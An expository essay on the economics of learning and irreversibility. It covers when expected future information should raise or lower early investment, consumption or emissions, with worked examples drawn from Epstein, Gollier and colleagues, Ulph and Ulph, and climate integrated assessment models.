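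Suppose first that machines and workers are poor replacements for each other, with output $K^{1/4}L^{1/2}$ from $K$ machines and $L$ workers. If the firm expects a price of $p$ when it hires, its best profit before paying for the machines is $p^2\sqrt{K}/4w$, where $w$ is the wage. The value of another machine therefore rises with the square of the expected price, a convex function. Let the price be 1 or 3 with equal probability. If the firm learns nothing before hiring, it expects a price of 2, and the square is 4. If it learns the price before hiring, the square is 1 or 9, which averages 5. Another machine is then worth 25 percent more, because the firm will hire many workers when the price is high and they will need machines. The firm should therefore buy 56 percent more machines.

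Now suppose that machines and workers can do exactly the same job, so that output is $2\sqrt{K+L}$. A machine costs 1 and a worker costs 1.2. With no news, the firm buys 4 machines and hires nobody. With full news, it buys only about 1.6 machines, then hires 4.7 workers if the price is high and none if it is low. Hiring here is like ordering more machines later at a higher cost. In Epstein's separate example about the timing of orders, better information also makes the early order smaller.

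For production functions with a constant elasticity of substitution, Epstein used a result by Richard Hartman to find when learning lowers the purchase of machines and when it raises it. The elasticity, $\sigma$, is the percentage by which a firm changes its ratio of machines to workers when their relative price changes by 1 percent. The exponent $\mu$ measures returns to scale, so that doubling both inputs multiplies output by $2^\mu$, with $\mu$ below 1. Learning lowers the purchase of machines if $\sigma$ is greater than $1/(1-\mu)$ and raises it if $\sigma$ is smaller. This threshold is 4 in the first example, where $\sigma$ is 1, and 2 in the second, where $\sigma$ is infinite.

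As $\mu$ approaches 1, the line rises without limit. This fits the finding in *Option Value and Flexibility* (Salanié and Treich, 2009) that learning raises investment for a function of this kind with constant returns to scale.

### When the first choice affects later welfare directly

First-period farmland affects the second period only by limiting how much farmland the planner can have then. The firm's machines also help produce its later output, so they affect its later payoff directly. Gollier and colleagues credit Freixas and Laffont (1984), in *On the Irreversibility Effect*, with noticing that the effect can go in the counterintuitive direction in that case.

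The difficulty shows up in the slope. When no limit binds, it is

$$J_x=\sum_i \pi_i\,\frac{\partial B_2}{\partial x}\big(x,\,x_2^*(\pi),\,z_i\big)$$

where $x_2^*(\pi)$ is the best second choice for the beliefs $\pi$. Beliefs enter this expression twice. As weights on the states they enter in a straight line and cause no bending. But they also change the best second choice, and that can bend the slope either way, depending on how the curvature of the payoff itself changes. These are third derivatives, and analysts seldom have good evidence about them.

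Salanié and Treich show that for most payoff functions, whether learning raises or lowers the first choice depends on the starting beliefs and on the particular signal. The exceptions include all payoffs that are linear in the uncertain quantity, but even for these, the direction of the effect depends on third derivatives.

They also find that the classic result for conservation depends on treating irreversibility as an absolute limit. In their version of Arrow and Fisher's problem, a planner cuts a share $a$ of a forest now and a share $b$ later. The planner faces smooth costs $C_1(b)+C_2(1-a-b)$ instead of strict limits against replanting or cutting more than the whole forest. With these costs, learning reduces early cutting if the third derivatives of both cost functions are negative. If both are positive, the same formula implies that learning increases early cutting, and if the costs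 are quadratic, learning has no effect.

The classic result still holds when smooth costs closely approximate an absolute limit, because a cost that shoots up as an option runs out, such as $1/b$, has a negative third derivative. The problem arises when people can repair harm at a gradually rising cost, which is common in environmental policy.

### The simplest model of global warming

With greenhouse gases, the first choice affects later welfare directly, because today's emissions continue to do harm in the future. Ulph and Ulph showed that even the simplest model of global warming satisfies neither of Epstein's conditions.

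In their model, as Salanié and Treich present it, emissions $x$ now and $x_2$ later bring benefits $F(x)+G(x_2)$ and cause damage $zD(x+x_2)$, where the severity $z$ is uncertain. A version with invented numbers shows what goes wrong. Let emissions of $e$ in either period bring a benefit of $100e-e^2/2$, and let the damage be $z(x+x_2)^2/2$. Without any damage, the country would emit 100 in each period. If it expects a severity of $m$ after the news, its best later emissions are $(100-mx)/(1+m)$, or zero if that number is negative. The slope is then

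$$J_x=-(100+x)\,\frac{m}{1+m}\ \text{ if } x_2>0, \qquad J_x=-mx\ \text{ if } x_2=0$$

While later emissions are positive, the slope is convex. Greater severity makes today's emissions more harmful, but by less and less, because the country responds by emitting less later. Once later emissions reach zero, the country cannot cut any more, so each further increase in severity does its full harm, and the slope bends downward at that point. Because the slope is neither convex nor concave throughout, neither of Epstein's conditions holds.

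Suppose that $z$ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. If the country will learn nothing about $z$ before the second period, it should emit 50 in each period. If it will learn $z$ exactly, it should emit 60 now, then 100 later if $z$ is 0 (no damage) or 20 if $z$ is 1. Expecting to learn raises early emissions because the country can compensate by emitting less later if necessary. Unlike the earlier equipment examples, this one has no sunk abatement capital, so the result does not depend on money wasted on unnecessary cuts.

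Ulph and Ulph derived their own sufficient condition for the irreversibility effect. In this model, the effect is certain to hold if a country with no news coming would emit so much now that its best later emissions are zero. An extra ton today then does expected harm of $m_0x$, where $m_0$ is the expected severity before any news. With news, the harm after each message is $m(x+x_2)$. This is never less than $mx$, because later emissions cannot be negative, and the average of $mx$ over the messages is $m_0x$. An extra ton today therefore does at least as much expected harm with news as without it, so learning lowers early emissions or leaves them unchanged. The condition is demanding, and Gollier and colleagues thought it rather unlikely that people would ever want to emit a negative amount.

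To find out which influence was stronger in practice, Ulph and Ulph added uncertainty, learning and irreversibility to David Maddison's 1994 empirical model of global warming. For most of the parameter values they tried, the prospect of better information lowered the best level of current abatement.

The research compares policies with and without learning, both of which may involve large cuts in carbon dioxide emissions. It therefore does not imply that cutting emissions would be economically damaging, which is how Times Higher Education reported it. In the numerical example, learning raises early emissions from 50 to 60, but a country that expects to learn still emits 40 percent less than it would if emissions were harmless.

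The finding also depends on the shape of the benefits and the damage. Salanié and Treich show that, when later emissions stay positive, learning raises early emissions if

$$\Big[\,2\,\frac{-G''}{G'}-\frac{G'''}{-G''}\Big]+\Big[\,2\,\frac{D''}{D'}-\frac{D'''}{D''}\Big]>0$$

and lowers them if the sum is negative. For quadratic functions the third derivatives are zero, so the sum is positive. With suitable logarithmic functions it is zero, and with suitable square-root functions it is negative. A modeler who picks quadratic functions because they are easy to solve has therefore already decided the direction of the effect, unless the floor on emissions matters. Salanié and Treich accordingly urge caution about such choices in simulations. Lange and Treich (2008), in *Uncertainty, learning and ambiguity in economic models on climate policy*, conclude that learning is not a general argument for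 either more or fewer emissions today, and that one has to study the specific costs and benefits over time.

### Does the effect hold more widely than that?

Narain and colleagues replied that economists had become too pessimistic. They define the irreversibility effect as holding when better information does not move the first choice further from the option that leaves the most flexibility. They argue that the effect, so defined, is widespread, and that several conditions others had called necessary are only sufficient.

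One of these conditions comes from Freixas and Laffont, for problems like the farmland one, where the first choice affects the later payoff only by limiting the second choice. Their condition is that the payoff is strictly quasi-concave, which for a single choice means roughly that it has only one peak. They supported it with an example in which the condition fails and better information does not favor more precaution now.

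To retell the example in terms of land, suppose a planner must decide how much to keep for later use. There are two equally likely states. In the first, the benefit of using the land rises steadily. In the second, it rises and falls in equal waves, with peaks at 1, 3 and 5 units. Keeping land is free up to 2.5 units, and each further unit costs 25 percent more than the expected benefit it brings from the first state alone. If the planner will learn nothing about the state before using the land, they keep about 2.8 units, because just beyond 2.5 the benefit in the second state is rising toward its second peak. If the planner will learn the state first, they will use only 1 unit in the second state, where the first peak is as high as the second. Land beyond 2.5 units would then be useful only in the first state, which doesn't justify its cost, so the planner keeps 2.5 units and has fewer options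 than without learning.

Narain and colleagues are right that one such example cannot prove the condition necessary, and they offer an altered version to show this. A simple change is enough to confirm it. If land becomes costly to keep beyond 1.5 units instead of 2.5, the planner keeps 1.5 units with or without news, so learning no longer reduces flexibility even though the waves remain.

Narain and colleagues make the same objection to Gollier and colleagues, who called their conditions on attitude to risk, including prudence, necessary and sufficient. The two sides mean different things by "necessary". Gollier and colleagues wanted to know when *any* improvement in information would move the first choice the same way. Epstein's condition is necessary for that, because when it fails, some signals push the choice the other way. Narain and colleagues ask about one particular improvement,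 which may well favor flexibility even though others would not. The weaker requirement is enough for someone who knows exactly which improvement in information is coming, but a general rule for setting policy before anyone knows how the science will develop needs the stronger one.

Narain and colleagues say Epstein holds that the effect fails whenever the first choice directly affects later benefits, but his paper claims only that the effect's direction is ambiguous in his models of the firm and of saving. They also reinterpret his model of the firm: they suggest measuring the firm's flexibility by the range of output it can reach. In the example where workers and machines do the same job, suppose the firm can hire up to 5 workers. With 4 machines it can produce between 4 and 6 units, and with 1.6 machines between 2.5 and 5.1, a wider range. When workers are poor replacements for machines,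 having more machines widens the range. Learning therefore moves the firm toward a wider range of output in both cases.

The calculation is correct, but it doesn't restore a simple rule. To tell which investment is more flexible, an analyst must know the elasticity of substitution and the returns to scale, which also determine the direction of learning's effect in Epstein's version. Other measures of flexibility can even give the opposite answer. Salanié and Treich find that, where their conditions give a definite direction, learning favors first choices that increase the loss from later mistakes, because a better-informed decision-maker will make fewer mistakes. They think such choices look less flexible. A firm with many machines can vary its output widely, but it also loses more if it hires the wrong number of workers.

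Narain and colleagues accept that the effect fails in Epstein's model of saving. In that model, a person spreads wealth over three periods and, before the second decision, learns something about the return on savings from the second period to the third. Saving more at first keeps more options open. Learning makes those options more valuable, which is a reason to save more, but it also improves the person's prospects, which is a reason to spend more now. The outcome depends on the elasticity of intertemporal substitution, which measures how willing people are to shift consumption from one period to another. Learning raises early saving if this elasticity is above 1, lowers it if the elasticity is below 1, and has no effect if it is exactly 1.

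In Epstein's model, this elasticity is the inverse of relative risk aversion, so strong risk aversion could equally cause the failure. Narain and colleagues separated the two in simulations with more general preferences. Learning never reduced saving unless the elasticity was below 1, however risk-averse the person was. In *The irreversibility effect in environmental decisionmaking*, Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2007) again conclude that low willingness to substitute over time makes the effect fail.

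The 2002 paper calls this failure somewhat special, because the usual way to evaluate an investment is to add up its discounted benefits. But economists often assume a relative risk aversion of 2, which makes the elasticity one half under standard preferences.

The global warming example is a more serious problem for their argument. The country in it is risk-neutral, its benefits add up over time, and each benefit function has a single peak. Emitting 50 in the first period leaves any total of 50 or more possible, while emitting 60 rules out totals below 60. Emitting 50 therefore leaves more options open, but the country emits 60 when it expects to learn.

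## How does attitude to risk decide the direction?

The country in the global warming example was indifferent to risk, and the prospect of learning led it to emit more now. Gollier and colleagues asked what a society that dislikes risk should do in a similar situation. They found that the prospect of learning can move its initial choice in either direction, depending on the shape of its utility function, which describes how much it values each level of consumption.

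### A good that may prove toxic

In their model, people consume a good in two periods. The good is free, but it may be toxic, and any damage comes in the second period. A share $\delta$ of what people consumed in the first period remains toxic in the second. Damage is proportional to the accumulated amount, $\delta c_1+c_2$, and nobody knows at first how much damage each unit does. Between the two periods, a signal $y$ brings news about this damage per unit, $x$. The society solves

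$$\max_{c_1}\Big\{u(c_1)+E_y\max_{c_2}E_{x|y}\,v\big(c_2-x(\delta c_1+c_2)\big)\Big\}$$

The functions $u$ and $v$ give the utility of consumption in the first and second periods. Both rise more slowly as consumption grows, so a loss hurts more than an equal gain helps, and the society dislikes risk. Damage is measured in units of lost consumption, so if $x$ is 0.8, consuming a unit in the second period brings a net gain of 0.2, and if $x$ is 1.15, a net loss of 0.15.

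However toxic the good proves to be, the society can offset each toxic unit left over from the first period by consuming exactly one unit less in the second. This keeps the accumulated amount, and so the damage, the same as it would have been without the leftover unit. (The model at first lets later consumption fall below zero if necessary.) Early consumption is therefore like spending savings. The second period is like an investment decision, in which the society chooses its exposure, $C=\delta c_1+c_2$, to a bet that returns $1-x$ per unit.

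Better information lets the society invest more wisely. As in Epstein's model of saving, that can lead people to save either more or less.

### Richer on average but more exposed

The simulation parameters from Gollier and colleagues illustrate both influences. The damage per unit is either 0.8 or 1.15, with equal probability, and the society has 100 units of other consumption in each period. A signal raises the probability of low damage to 70 percent or lowers it to 30 percent. Suppose that the society consumed none of the good in the first period and has logarithmic utility, which means a relative risk aversion of 1.

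| | Best exposure | Later consumption if damage is low | Later consumption if damage is high |
|---|---|---|---|
| No news | 83 | 116.7 | 87.5 |
| Good news | 317 | 163.3 | 52.5 |
| Bad news | −150 | 70 | 122.5 |

After bad news, the best exposure is negative, so the society is better off if damage proves high. The signal raises average later consumption from 102 to 118. A society that expects to be richer worries less about the future and so consumes more now, which Gollier and colleagues call a wealth effect.

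The signal also makes later consumption more variable, because the society bets much more after good news. The worst outcome falls from 87.5 to 52.5. When its future becomes riskier, a prudent society saves more and so consumes less now, which is called the precautionary effect.

With logarithmic utility, the value of one more unit of consumption is 1 divided by the level of consumption. This value averages 0.01 with or without the signal, so the two effects cancel exactly. If relative risk aversion is 0.5, and the society chooses its exposures accordingly, the signal raises the average value of an extra unit of later consumption by 8 percent, which favors consuming less now. If relative risk aversion is 2, the signal lowers that value by 4 percent, which favors consuming more now.

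### Why prudence must exceed twice risk aversion

Absolute risk aversion, $A=-v''/v'$, measures how quickly the value of an extra unit falls as consumption rises, and determines the wealth effect. Absolute prudence, $P=-v'''/v''$, determines the precautionary effect. The economist Miles Kimball introduced this measure in 1990 to explain why people save more when their future income is riskier. Gollier and colleagues showed that better information is a reason for restraint now only if prudence is at least twice risk aversion, $P\ge 2A$.

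The factor of two is easiest to derive when the risk is small. Let $m$ be the average net return on a unit of exposure, after the news, and let $s$ be the average of the squared return. The best exposure is then about $m/(As)$. Substituting this into the average value of an extra unit gives

$$E\,v'\approx v'\Big[1+\Big(\frac{P}{2A}-1\Big)\frac{m^2}{s}\Big]$$

The $-1$ is the wealth effect and $P/2A$ is the precautionary effect. Better information raises the average of $m^2/s$, since clearer news gives the society better odds to bet on. It therefore raises the value of an extra later unit if $P$ is greater than $2A$, and lowers it if $P$ is less than $2A$.

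Economists often assume that relative risk aversion is a constant, $g$. The value of an extra unit is then $c^{-g}$, and differentiating it gives

$$A=\frac{g}{c},\qquad P=\frac{g+1}{c}$$

So $P>2A$ means $g+1>2g$, or $g<1$. A more risk-averse society is also more prudent, but the ratio of its prudence to its risk aversion is lower. The ratio is 3 when $g$ is 0.5, 2 when $g$ is 1, and 1.5 when $g$ is 2.

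Many economists accept a weaker condition, $P\ge A$, which means that people become more willing to take a bet of a given size as they get richer. This condition is necessary but not sufficient for learning to favor restraint in the model. If wealth doesn't affect willingness to take such a bet, $P$ equals $A$, and better information raises early consumption.

As in Epstein's model of saving, $g$ represents both dislike of risk and unwillingness to shift consumption between periods. Better information always raises the certain consumption that the society would accept in exchange for each unit of resources carried into the second period, much as a higher interest rate raises the return on savings. Risk aversion affects only the size of this increase. Whether the society then holds back more again depends on whether its elasticity of intertemporal substitution is above or below 1.

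### Where the condition is enough

Three cases allow a definite answer. In the first, the utility function has linear risk tolerance, meaning that $1/A$ is a straight-line function of consumption, as it is with constant relative risk aversion. If $P>2A$ for such a function, any improvement in information reduces early consumption, whatever the risk. For other utility functions, $P\ge 2A$ is enough for the same result if the risk is small, or if damage can take only two values, as when a substance is either harmless or toxic to a known degree.

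Gollier and colleagues proved that for any utility function without linear risk tolerance, better information lowers early consumption in some situations and raises it in others, depending on the risk. They concluded that attitude to risk alone cannot justify the precautionary principle, and suggested asking which kinds of risk call for it.

De Lara (2009), in *Preferences Yielding the "Precautionary Effect"*, explains why so few utility functions give a general answer. To compare two levels of early consumption, one subtracts the best later payoff after one from the best later payoff after the other, for each possible belief. Both payoffs bend upward as beliefs change, but the difference between two such curves can bend either way. De Lara found a condition that makes it bend one way throughout. In the model of toxic consumption, the condition is that stretching and shifting the scale of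 consumption multiplies the value of an extra unit by the same factor everywhere:

$$v'(\alpha x+\beta)=M\,v'(x)$$

The utility functions that Gollier and colleagues used have this property. De Lara concludes that every signal favors precaution only under a restricted class of preferences.

### When people cannot undo past consumption

So far, the society could choose negative consumption after bad news, which removes the toxic stock faster than it decays. In the logarithmic example, it removed 150 units that nobody had consumed. Gollier and colleagues therefore added the constraint that $c_2$ cannot be negative.

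This floor is another reason for restraint, like the floor on emissions in the global warming example. A leftover unit that people cannot offset does its full harm. In the toxic-good example, that harm averages 1.045 units of consumption after bad news, instead of exactly 1. Better information makes very bad news more likely, so the society is more likely to reach the floor. If $P\ge 2A$, the irreversibility and precautionary effects both favor restraint, and the result holds under the same conditions with or without the floor.

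Gollier and colleagues simulated the model with $\delta=0.9$ and 100 units of other consumption in each period. They varied the signal from useless to one that moves the probability of low damage to 70 or 30 percent. They presented most results as graphs, but solving the model with their parameters gives the following levels of early consumption.

| Relative risk aversion | Useless signal | 70/30 signal, no floor | 70/30 signal, with floor |
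|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10.0 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| 1 | 5.6 | 5.6 | 4.3 |
| 2 | 2.9 | 4.0 | 3.1 |

For a risk aversion of 0.5, Gollier and colleagues report a fall from 10 to 4 without the floor and to less than 2 with it. But their parameters give 2.3 without the floor, not 4, so the floor adds less to the effect of learning than they suggest.

When risk aversion is 1, only the floor on consumption matters. It has no effect until the signal is good enough that bad news would make people want negative consumption, which happens when the signal moves the probability by somewhat more than five percentage points. Beyond that, better signals lead to more restraint.

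When risk aversion is 2, the two effects oppose each other. Without the floor, better information steadily raises early consumption. With the floor, the direction depends on how good the signal already is, so the society's attitude to risk alone isn't enough to predict it. A small improvement in the signal slightly lowers early consumption if the signal currently moves the probability to 57.5 or 42.5 percent, but raises it if the signal moves the probability to 67.5 or 32.5 percent.

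Gollier and colleagues expected the result to reverse if the constraint kept later consumption from rising instead of from falling below zero. Kolstad's sunk pollution-control equipment imposes an upper limit of this kind.

### Logarithmic utility and estimates of risk aversion

Many climate-economy models of the 1990s assumed logarithmic utility, which means a relative risk aversion of 1. William Nordhaus, Alan Manne, Richard Richels and others found that learning had little or no effect on the best policy, and people used such findings to argue for modest cuts in carbon dioxide over the following decade. Gollier and colleagues suggested that the choice of utility function might explain the findings. With logarithmic utility and no binding floor on emissions, the wealth effect and the precautionary effect cancel, whatever climate data the modeler uses.

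They offered this only as a possible explanation and called for tests in a model closer to Nordhaus's. In their own model, damage is proportional to the accumulated stock, while climate models usually make damage rise faster than that. The quadratic example of global warming showed that the shape of the damage function can itself determine the effect of learning.

Economists have found $g$ hard to measure. Gollier and colleagues noted that estimates ran from 0.1 to 100, and that a value of around 30 would be needed to explain why shares have earned so much more than safe assets. Elminejad, Havranek and Irsova (2025), in *Relative Risk Aversion*, collected 1,021 estimates from 92 studies. After they corrected for selective publication by researchers and journals, the mean was 1 in economics and between 2 and 7 in finance. They found that modelers systematically assume higher values than the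 estimates support.

A value of 1 is the borderline, where learning matters in the toxic-good model only through the floor. With values of 2 to 7, the wealth effect is stronger than the precautionary effect, so learning favors consuming more now unless the floor's effect outweighs the difference. Attitude to risk gives the precautionary principle little support under either result. However, Elminejad and colleagues chose studies that separate risk aversion from willingness to shift consumption over time. If that willingness decides the direction, their averages indicate the direction only for people whose two attitudes are linked in the standard way.

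The evidence on prudence also has a gap. Gollier (2002) wrote in *Optimal prevention of unknown risks* that no reliable estimate of absolute prudence existed. Economists who infer prudence from risk aversion have to assume a particular form of utility, and that assumption fixes the ratio of prudence to risk aversion that they want to know.

### Learning from losses

Gollier's 2002 paper uses the same dividing line but reaches the opposite conclusion about precaution. In its model, people face a possible loss in each period. They don't know the probability of the loss, but they learn about it by seeing whether the loss occurs. Each dollar they spend on prevention reduces the loss by a fixed amount.

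A first loss makes people poorer and leads them to expect more losses. If relative risk aversion is above 1, this bad news raises the value of money, because the prospect of being poorer outweighs the effect of reducing their future exposure. The first loss therefore takes money away when money has become more valuable, so preventing it is worth more than if people had nothing to learn. If relative risk aversion is below 1, bad news lowers the value of money, and uncertainty about the probability of loss reduces early prevention.

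Gollier simulated people with a relative risk aversion of 2, for whom each dollar of prevention reduced the loss by two dollars. When the probability of loss was equally likely to be 1 or 10 percent, the loss they left unprevented was 7 percent smaller than if they had known the probability was 5.5 percent. When it was equally likely to be 1 or 50 percent, the unprevented loss fell by more than 90 percent, from 50.4 to 4.5 percent of wealth. People acted as if the probability were 48 percent rather than its average of 25.5 percent.

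These comparisons isolate the effect of learning, because in a single decision with no later choices, someone who maximizes expected utility would treat an uncertain probability like its average. Here the news comes with the loss itself, whereas in the toxic-good model it comes from research and has no direct effect on anyone's wealth. Gollier infers from his other work that learning does not affect initial exposure when news comes from research, exposure does not accumulate, and relative risk aversion is constant.

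A relative risk aversion of 2 can thus support opposite policies, depending on how people learn. Gollier thought that in most of the cases he had in mind, including mad cow disease and global warming, people learned more from observed damage than from scientific progress. But his model leaves out accumulation, which is essential to global warming, and people see much of the damage long after they emit the gases. He named both as subjects for further work.

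### When people distrust the probabilities

All these results assume that people attach one probability to each possible state. Lange and Treich also considered people who dislike not knowing the probabilities, which economists call ambiguity aversion. In an experiment that Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961, one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Most people don't mind which color they bet on in either urn, but many prefer to bet on the first urn. Expected utility cannot explain this preference.

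Heal and Millner (2017), in *Uncertainty and Ambiguity in Environmental Economics*, argue that climate policy resembles the second urn. They show twenty published probability distributions for climate sensitivity, the long-run warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, and see no sound way to merge them into one. A decision-maker could judge each policy by the worst expected result that any of the distributions gives. A less extreme rule is to choose the policy $a$ that maximizes

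$$\sum_m \mu_m\,\Phi\big(EU_m(a)\big)$$

Here $EU_m$ is the expected utility under scientific model $m$, and $\mu_m$ is the decision-maker's confidence in that model. If $\Phi$ bends downward, the decision-maker dislikes disagreement between the models and acts as if those with lower expected utility were more likely. For example, two models that seem equally credible might give expected utilities of 10 and 40. If $\Phi$ is the logarithm, a decision-maker considering a small change in policy puts 80 percent of the weight on the model that gives 10.

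Ambiguity aversion can favor either deeper or shallower cuts in emissions, and Lange and Treich found no general direction even in a simple two-period model. Heal and Millner point out that the weights an ambiguity-averse decision-maker gives to different models depend on the policy. The model with the worst outcome may also be one in which cutting emissions is very expensive. AlphaGalileo's *Multiple climate ambiguities and optimal carbon emission abatement decisions* reports a numerical model in which the best policy without ambiguity cuts emissions by 51.5 percent. Aversion to ambiguity about climate sensitivity raises the cut to 56.9 percent, and aversion to ambiguity about economic damage raises it to 54.1 percent. Aversion to ambiguity about the cost of abatement lowers it to 48.8 percent.

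Economists also disagree about whether ambiguity aversion is reasonable. Howard Raiffa replied to Ellsberg that anyone can flip a coin to choose a color, which gives a known 50 percent chance of winning even with the second urn. Heal and Millner answer that this works because the urn is symmetrical, and that no comparable trick exists for most questions about the climate.

A more serious difficulty for a theory of learning is that people averse to ambiguity may plan a response to each possible piece of news and then want to abandon that plan when the news arrives. They might prefer to avoid free information, which someone who maximizes expected utility would never do. Some models of ambiguity aversion restore consistency by having people plan backward from their last decision, taking their later reactions into account.

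Jensen and Traeger (2022), in *Pricing an Unknown Climate*, put one of these consistent versions into Nordhaus's DICE model. Their planner is unsure about climate sensitivity, learns about it from yearly temperatures, and sets policy anticipating this learning. Moderately strong ambiguity aversion hardly changes the best carbon tax in their model. Millner, Dietz and Heal (2010) had found that ambiguity aversion could in some plausible cases greatly raise the value of cutting emissions, but they compared policies fixed in advance. Jensen and Traeger attribute their small effect to their planner's foresight and ability to respond to what happens. But their model also represents preferences and the climate differently from earlier models, so the comparison does not show how much of the difference comes from learning.

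## What did climate models find when they let policymakers learn?

The theory shows that learning can raise or lower early emissions, but not by how much. To estimate the size of the effect, economists use integrated assessment models, which join a model of the economy to a model of the climate. Nordhaus's DICE is the best-known example. In a typical model, production causes emissions, which build up and warm the planet, and a damage function converts the warming into lost income. The modeler then searches for the emissions cuts that best balance their cost against the damage they avoid. Cai (2020) points out in *The Role of Uncertainty in Controlling Climate Change* that most of these models assume people know the future, so anyone who wants to study learning has to add it.

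### One policy now, several later

The simplest way to add learning is a decision tree. The modeler lists a few possible states of the world, gives each a probability, and picks a date on which policymakers find out which state is true. Policymakers follow a single policy until that date, because they can't yet tell the states apart, and a separate policy for each state afterward. The modeler solves for all these policies together to minimize expected cost. Modelers call this "act then learn", as opposed to "learn then act", where policymakers know the true state before their first choice. The approach suits climate policy because people need to decide today only what to do today, as Webster, Jakobovits and Norton (2008) observe in *Learning about climate change and implications for near-term policy*.

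Here is a small decision tree with invented numbers. A country must keep its total emissions over two decades within a safe limit. This requires 12 units of cuts if the climate is sensitive and none if it isn't, and the two cases are equally likely. Cutting $a$ units in a decade costs $a^2$, so making all the cuts in one decade costs more than spreading them over both.

A country that knew the climate was sensitive would cut 6 units in each decade, and one that knew it wasn't would cut nothing. The average of these first-decade cuts is 3. But suppose the country finds out only after the first decade. It then cuts $a$ units now and, if the climate proves sensitive, the remaining $12-a$ later. The expected cost is

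$$a^2+\tfrac12(12-a)^2$$

which is lowest at $a=4$.

| Cut in the first decade | Expected cost, with news after the first decade |
|---|---|
| 0 | 72 |
| 3 (average of the best cuts under certainty) | 49.5 |
| 4 (best hedge) | 48 |
| 6 (best cut if the climate is sensitive) | 54 |

Cutting 3 units now is too little, because an extra unit would cost about 6 and the expected saving later would be 9. The saving comes from the case where the climate is sensitive and the country has to cut 9 units in the second decade, when an extra unit costs about 18. At 4 units, the cost and the expected saving are both 8.

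The average of the best cuts under certainty is sometimes the right first cut. If the milder case required 6 units of cuts instead of none, the best first cut would be 4.5, which is that average. But this depends on the numbers, and Cai warns that modelers can get badly biased results from a common shortcut, which is to solve the problem separately for many possible states and then average the answers.

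If the country could never learn which case it faced, it would have to prepare for the sensitive one and cut 6 units in each decade. In this tree, permanent uncertainty therefore raises the first cut from an average of 3 to 6, and the prospect of learning lowers it to 4. Comparing only the 3 with the 4 correctly shows that uncertainty calls for deeper early cuts, but it hides the reduction that comes from learning.

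### The early hedging studies

According to Webster, Manne and Richels made that comparison in their 1992 book *Buying Greenhouse Insurance*. It measures how much insurance to buy when policymakers expect to learn more later, but not the effect of learning, because Manne and Richels included no case in which policymakers never learn.

*A sequential-decision strategy for abating climate change* (Hammitt, Lempert and Schlesinger, 1992) compared moderate and aggressive emissions cuts for the decade from 1992 to 2002. Either would be followed by a long-term policy that could take account of what scientists had learned by then. *The impact of potential abrupt climate changes on near-term policy choices*, a follow-up by the same three researchers, applied this design to abrupt climate change. Because policymakers learn under both first-decade policies, the design can show which is the better start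 but not whether the prospect of learning changed the answer.

In *Global warming, let's take this decade to prepare*, Lempert and Hammitt (1993) argued that research on cleaner technology, institutional reform and technical aid to developing countries mattered more in the near term than binding emissions targets. Such measures make later emissions cuts easier without tying up much money in equipment that may prove unnecessary, so they partly avoid the conflict between the two irreversibilities.

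In the small tree, knowing the truth at the start lowers the expected cost from 48 to 36, so learning it a decade sooner is worth 12. Nordhaus and Popp (1996), in *What is the Value of Scientific Knowledge?*, did this kind of calculation with PRICE, a probabilistic extension of Nordhaus's earlier models. They found that resolving the uncertainty sooner was worth $1.5 billion to $2 billion for each year gained ($1 billion to $2 billion in the published version). Three quarters of the value came from learning about the damage from climate change and the cost of cutting emissions.

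We can't tell from a high value of information which way to adjust today's policy, though. According to Webster, the prospect of learning raised early cuts in Nordhaus's 1994 model and lowered them in Ulph and Ulph's simulation, but the effect was close to zero in both.

Kolstad's results in *Learning and stock effects in environmental regulation* (1996), in which people gradually resolve their uncertainty about damage, suggest that a temporary carbon tax may be better than a permanent one because it may encourage flexibility. A firm that expects the tax to lapse has less reason to buy equipment that takes decades to pay for itself, so less money is wasted if warming turns out to be mild. The tax still reduces emissions in the meantime. By contrast, Karp and Zhang (2006) report in *Regulation with anticipated learning about environmental damages* that learning had a negligible effect on emissions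 cuts in Kolstad's other 1996 paper, as long as investment in equipment was reversible.

### A model in which learning changed nothing today

Webster made the comparison the hedging studies lacked. He ran one version of MIT's Integrated Global System Model with full learning and another with none. In the model, twelve regions trade with one another, and the industrialized countries choose one limit on their emissions growth for 2010 to 2019 and another for 2020 to 2100. They are unsure about climate sensitivity, how quickly the ocean takes up heat and carbon, and how much economic damage warming does.

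The news made a large difference to the second choice. The countries had only a 6 percent chance of picking the same limit as they would have without it. But the best first choice in both versions was no limit at all.

Learning could not have made the first choice laxer than no limit, but Webster gives other evidence that this did not hide an effect. When he fitted simple cost functions to the model and solved for the best first choices, the answers with and without learning differed by only about 0.1 percent. He also lengthened the first period to forty years and tried discount rates from 0 to 10 percent, and the first choice was almost always the same with or without learning. In one of the few exceptions, learning favored stricter early limits, but this required an 85 percent chance of high climate sensitivity, an 85 percent chance of slow ocean uptake and at least a 95 percent chance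 of high damage. Experts considered such odds far too pessimistic.

The cause was the weak link between the two periods. The model includes some irreversibility on both sides, but the effects are small. Part of the polluting capital cannot move to other industries, so lax early limits make later cuts more expensive, and a warmer ocean absorbs less carbon, so early emissions make later ones more harmful. The damage function, which Webster borrowed from Nordhaus, is also nearly a straight line over the relevant range of carbon dioxide concentrations, so a ton emitted in 2030 does about the same harm regardless of emissions in 2015. Kolstad, and Ulph and Ulph, had attributed their own small effects to the fact that people would never want to emit less than zero. Webster thought the missing links between periods were a better explanation.

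To test this, Webster added a rough version of one such link, in which strict early limits speed up innovation and make later cuts cheaper. Learning then affected the first choice over a wide range of beliefs. It favored stricter early limits when expected damage was moderate and laxer ones when expected damage was high. Webster explains this by the regret policymakers anticipate. Those who mostly expect mild damage but see some chance of severe damage worry about learning that they did too little, while those who already expect severe damage worry about learning that they spent too much.

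Most models of the time left out induced innovation and changes in ocean circulation because nobody knew how to represent them well. Webster thought such models could not show whether learning matters to climate policy, so he did not conclude that it is irrelevant.

### When beliefs change every decade

A tree with a single learning date is a crude picture of science, which usually advances a little at a time. Recursive models handle gradual learning by treating beliefs as something that changes from period to period, like the stock of gases. If $S$ is the stock and $\chi$ describes current beliefs about damage, the best attainable value from now on satisfies

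$$J(S,\chi)=\max_x\big\{B(x)-E[D(S)]+\beta\,E\,J(S',\chi')\big\}$$

Here $B$ is the benefit of emitting $x$, $D$ is this period's damage, and $\beta$ discounts the future. $S'$ and $\chi'$ are next period's stock and beliefs. The last term averages over all the news that might arrive, so the planner takes into account that later decisions will be better informed.

Karp and Zhang solved a model of this kind in ten-year steps. The damage each decade rises with the square of the carbon stock above its preindustrial level, and policymakers don't know how steeply. They learn gradually, because random shocks also affect the damage they observe. Without learning, the best policy depends only on the expected steepness, however uncertain policymakers are about it. Any effect of uncertainty on the best policy therefore comes from learning.

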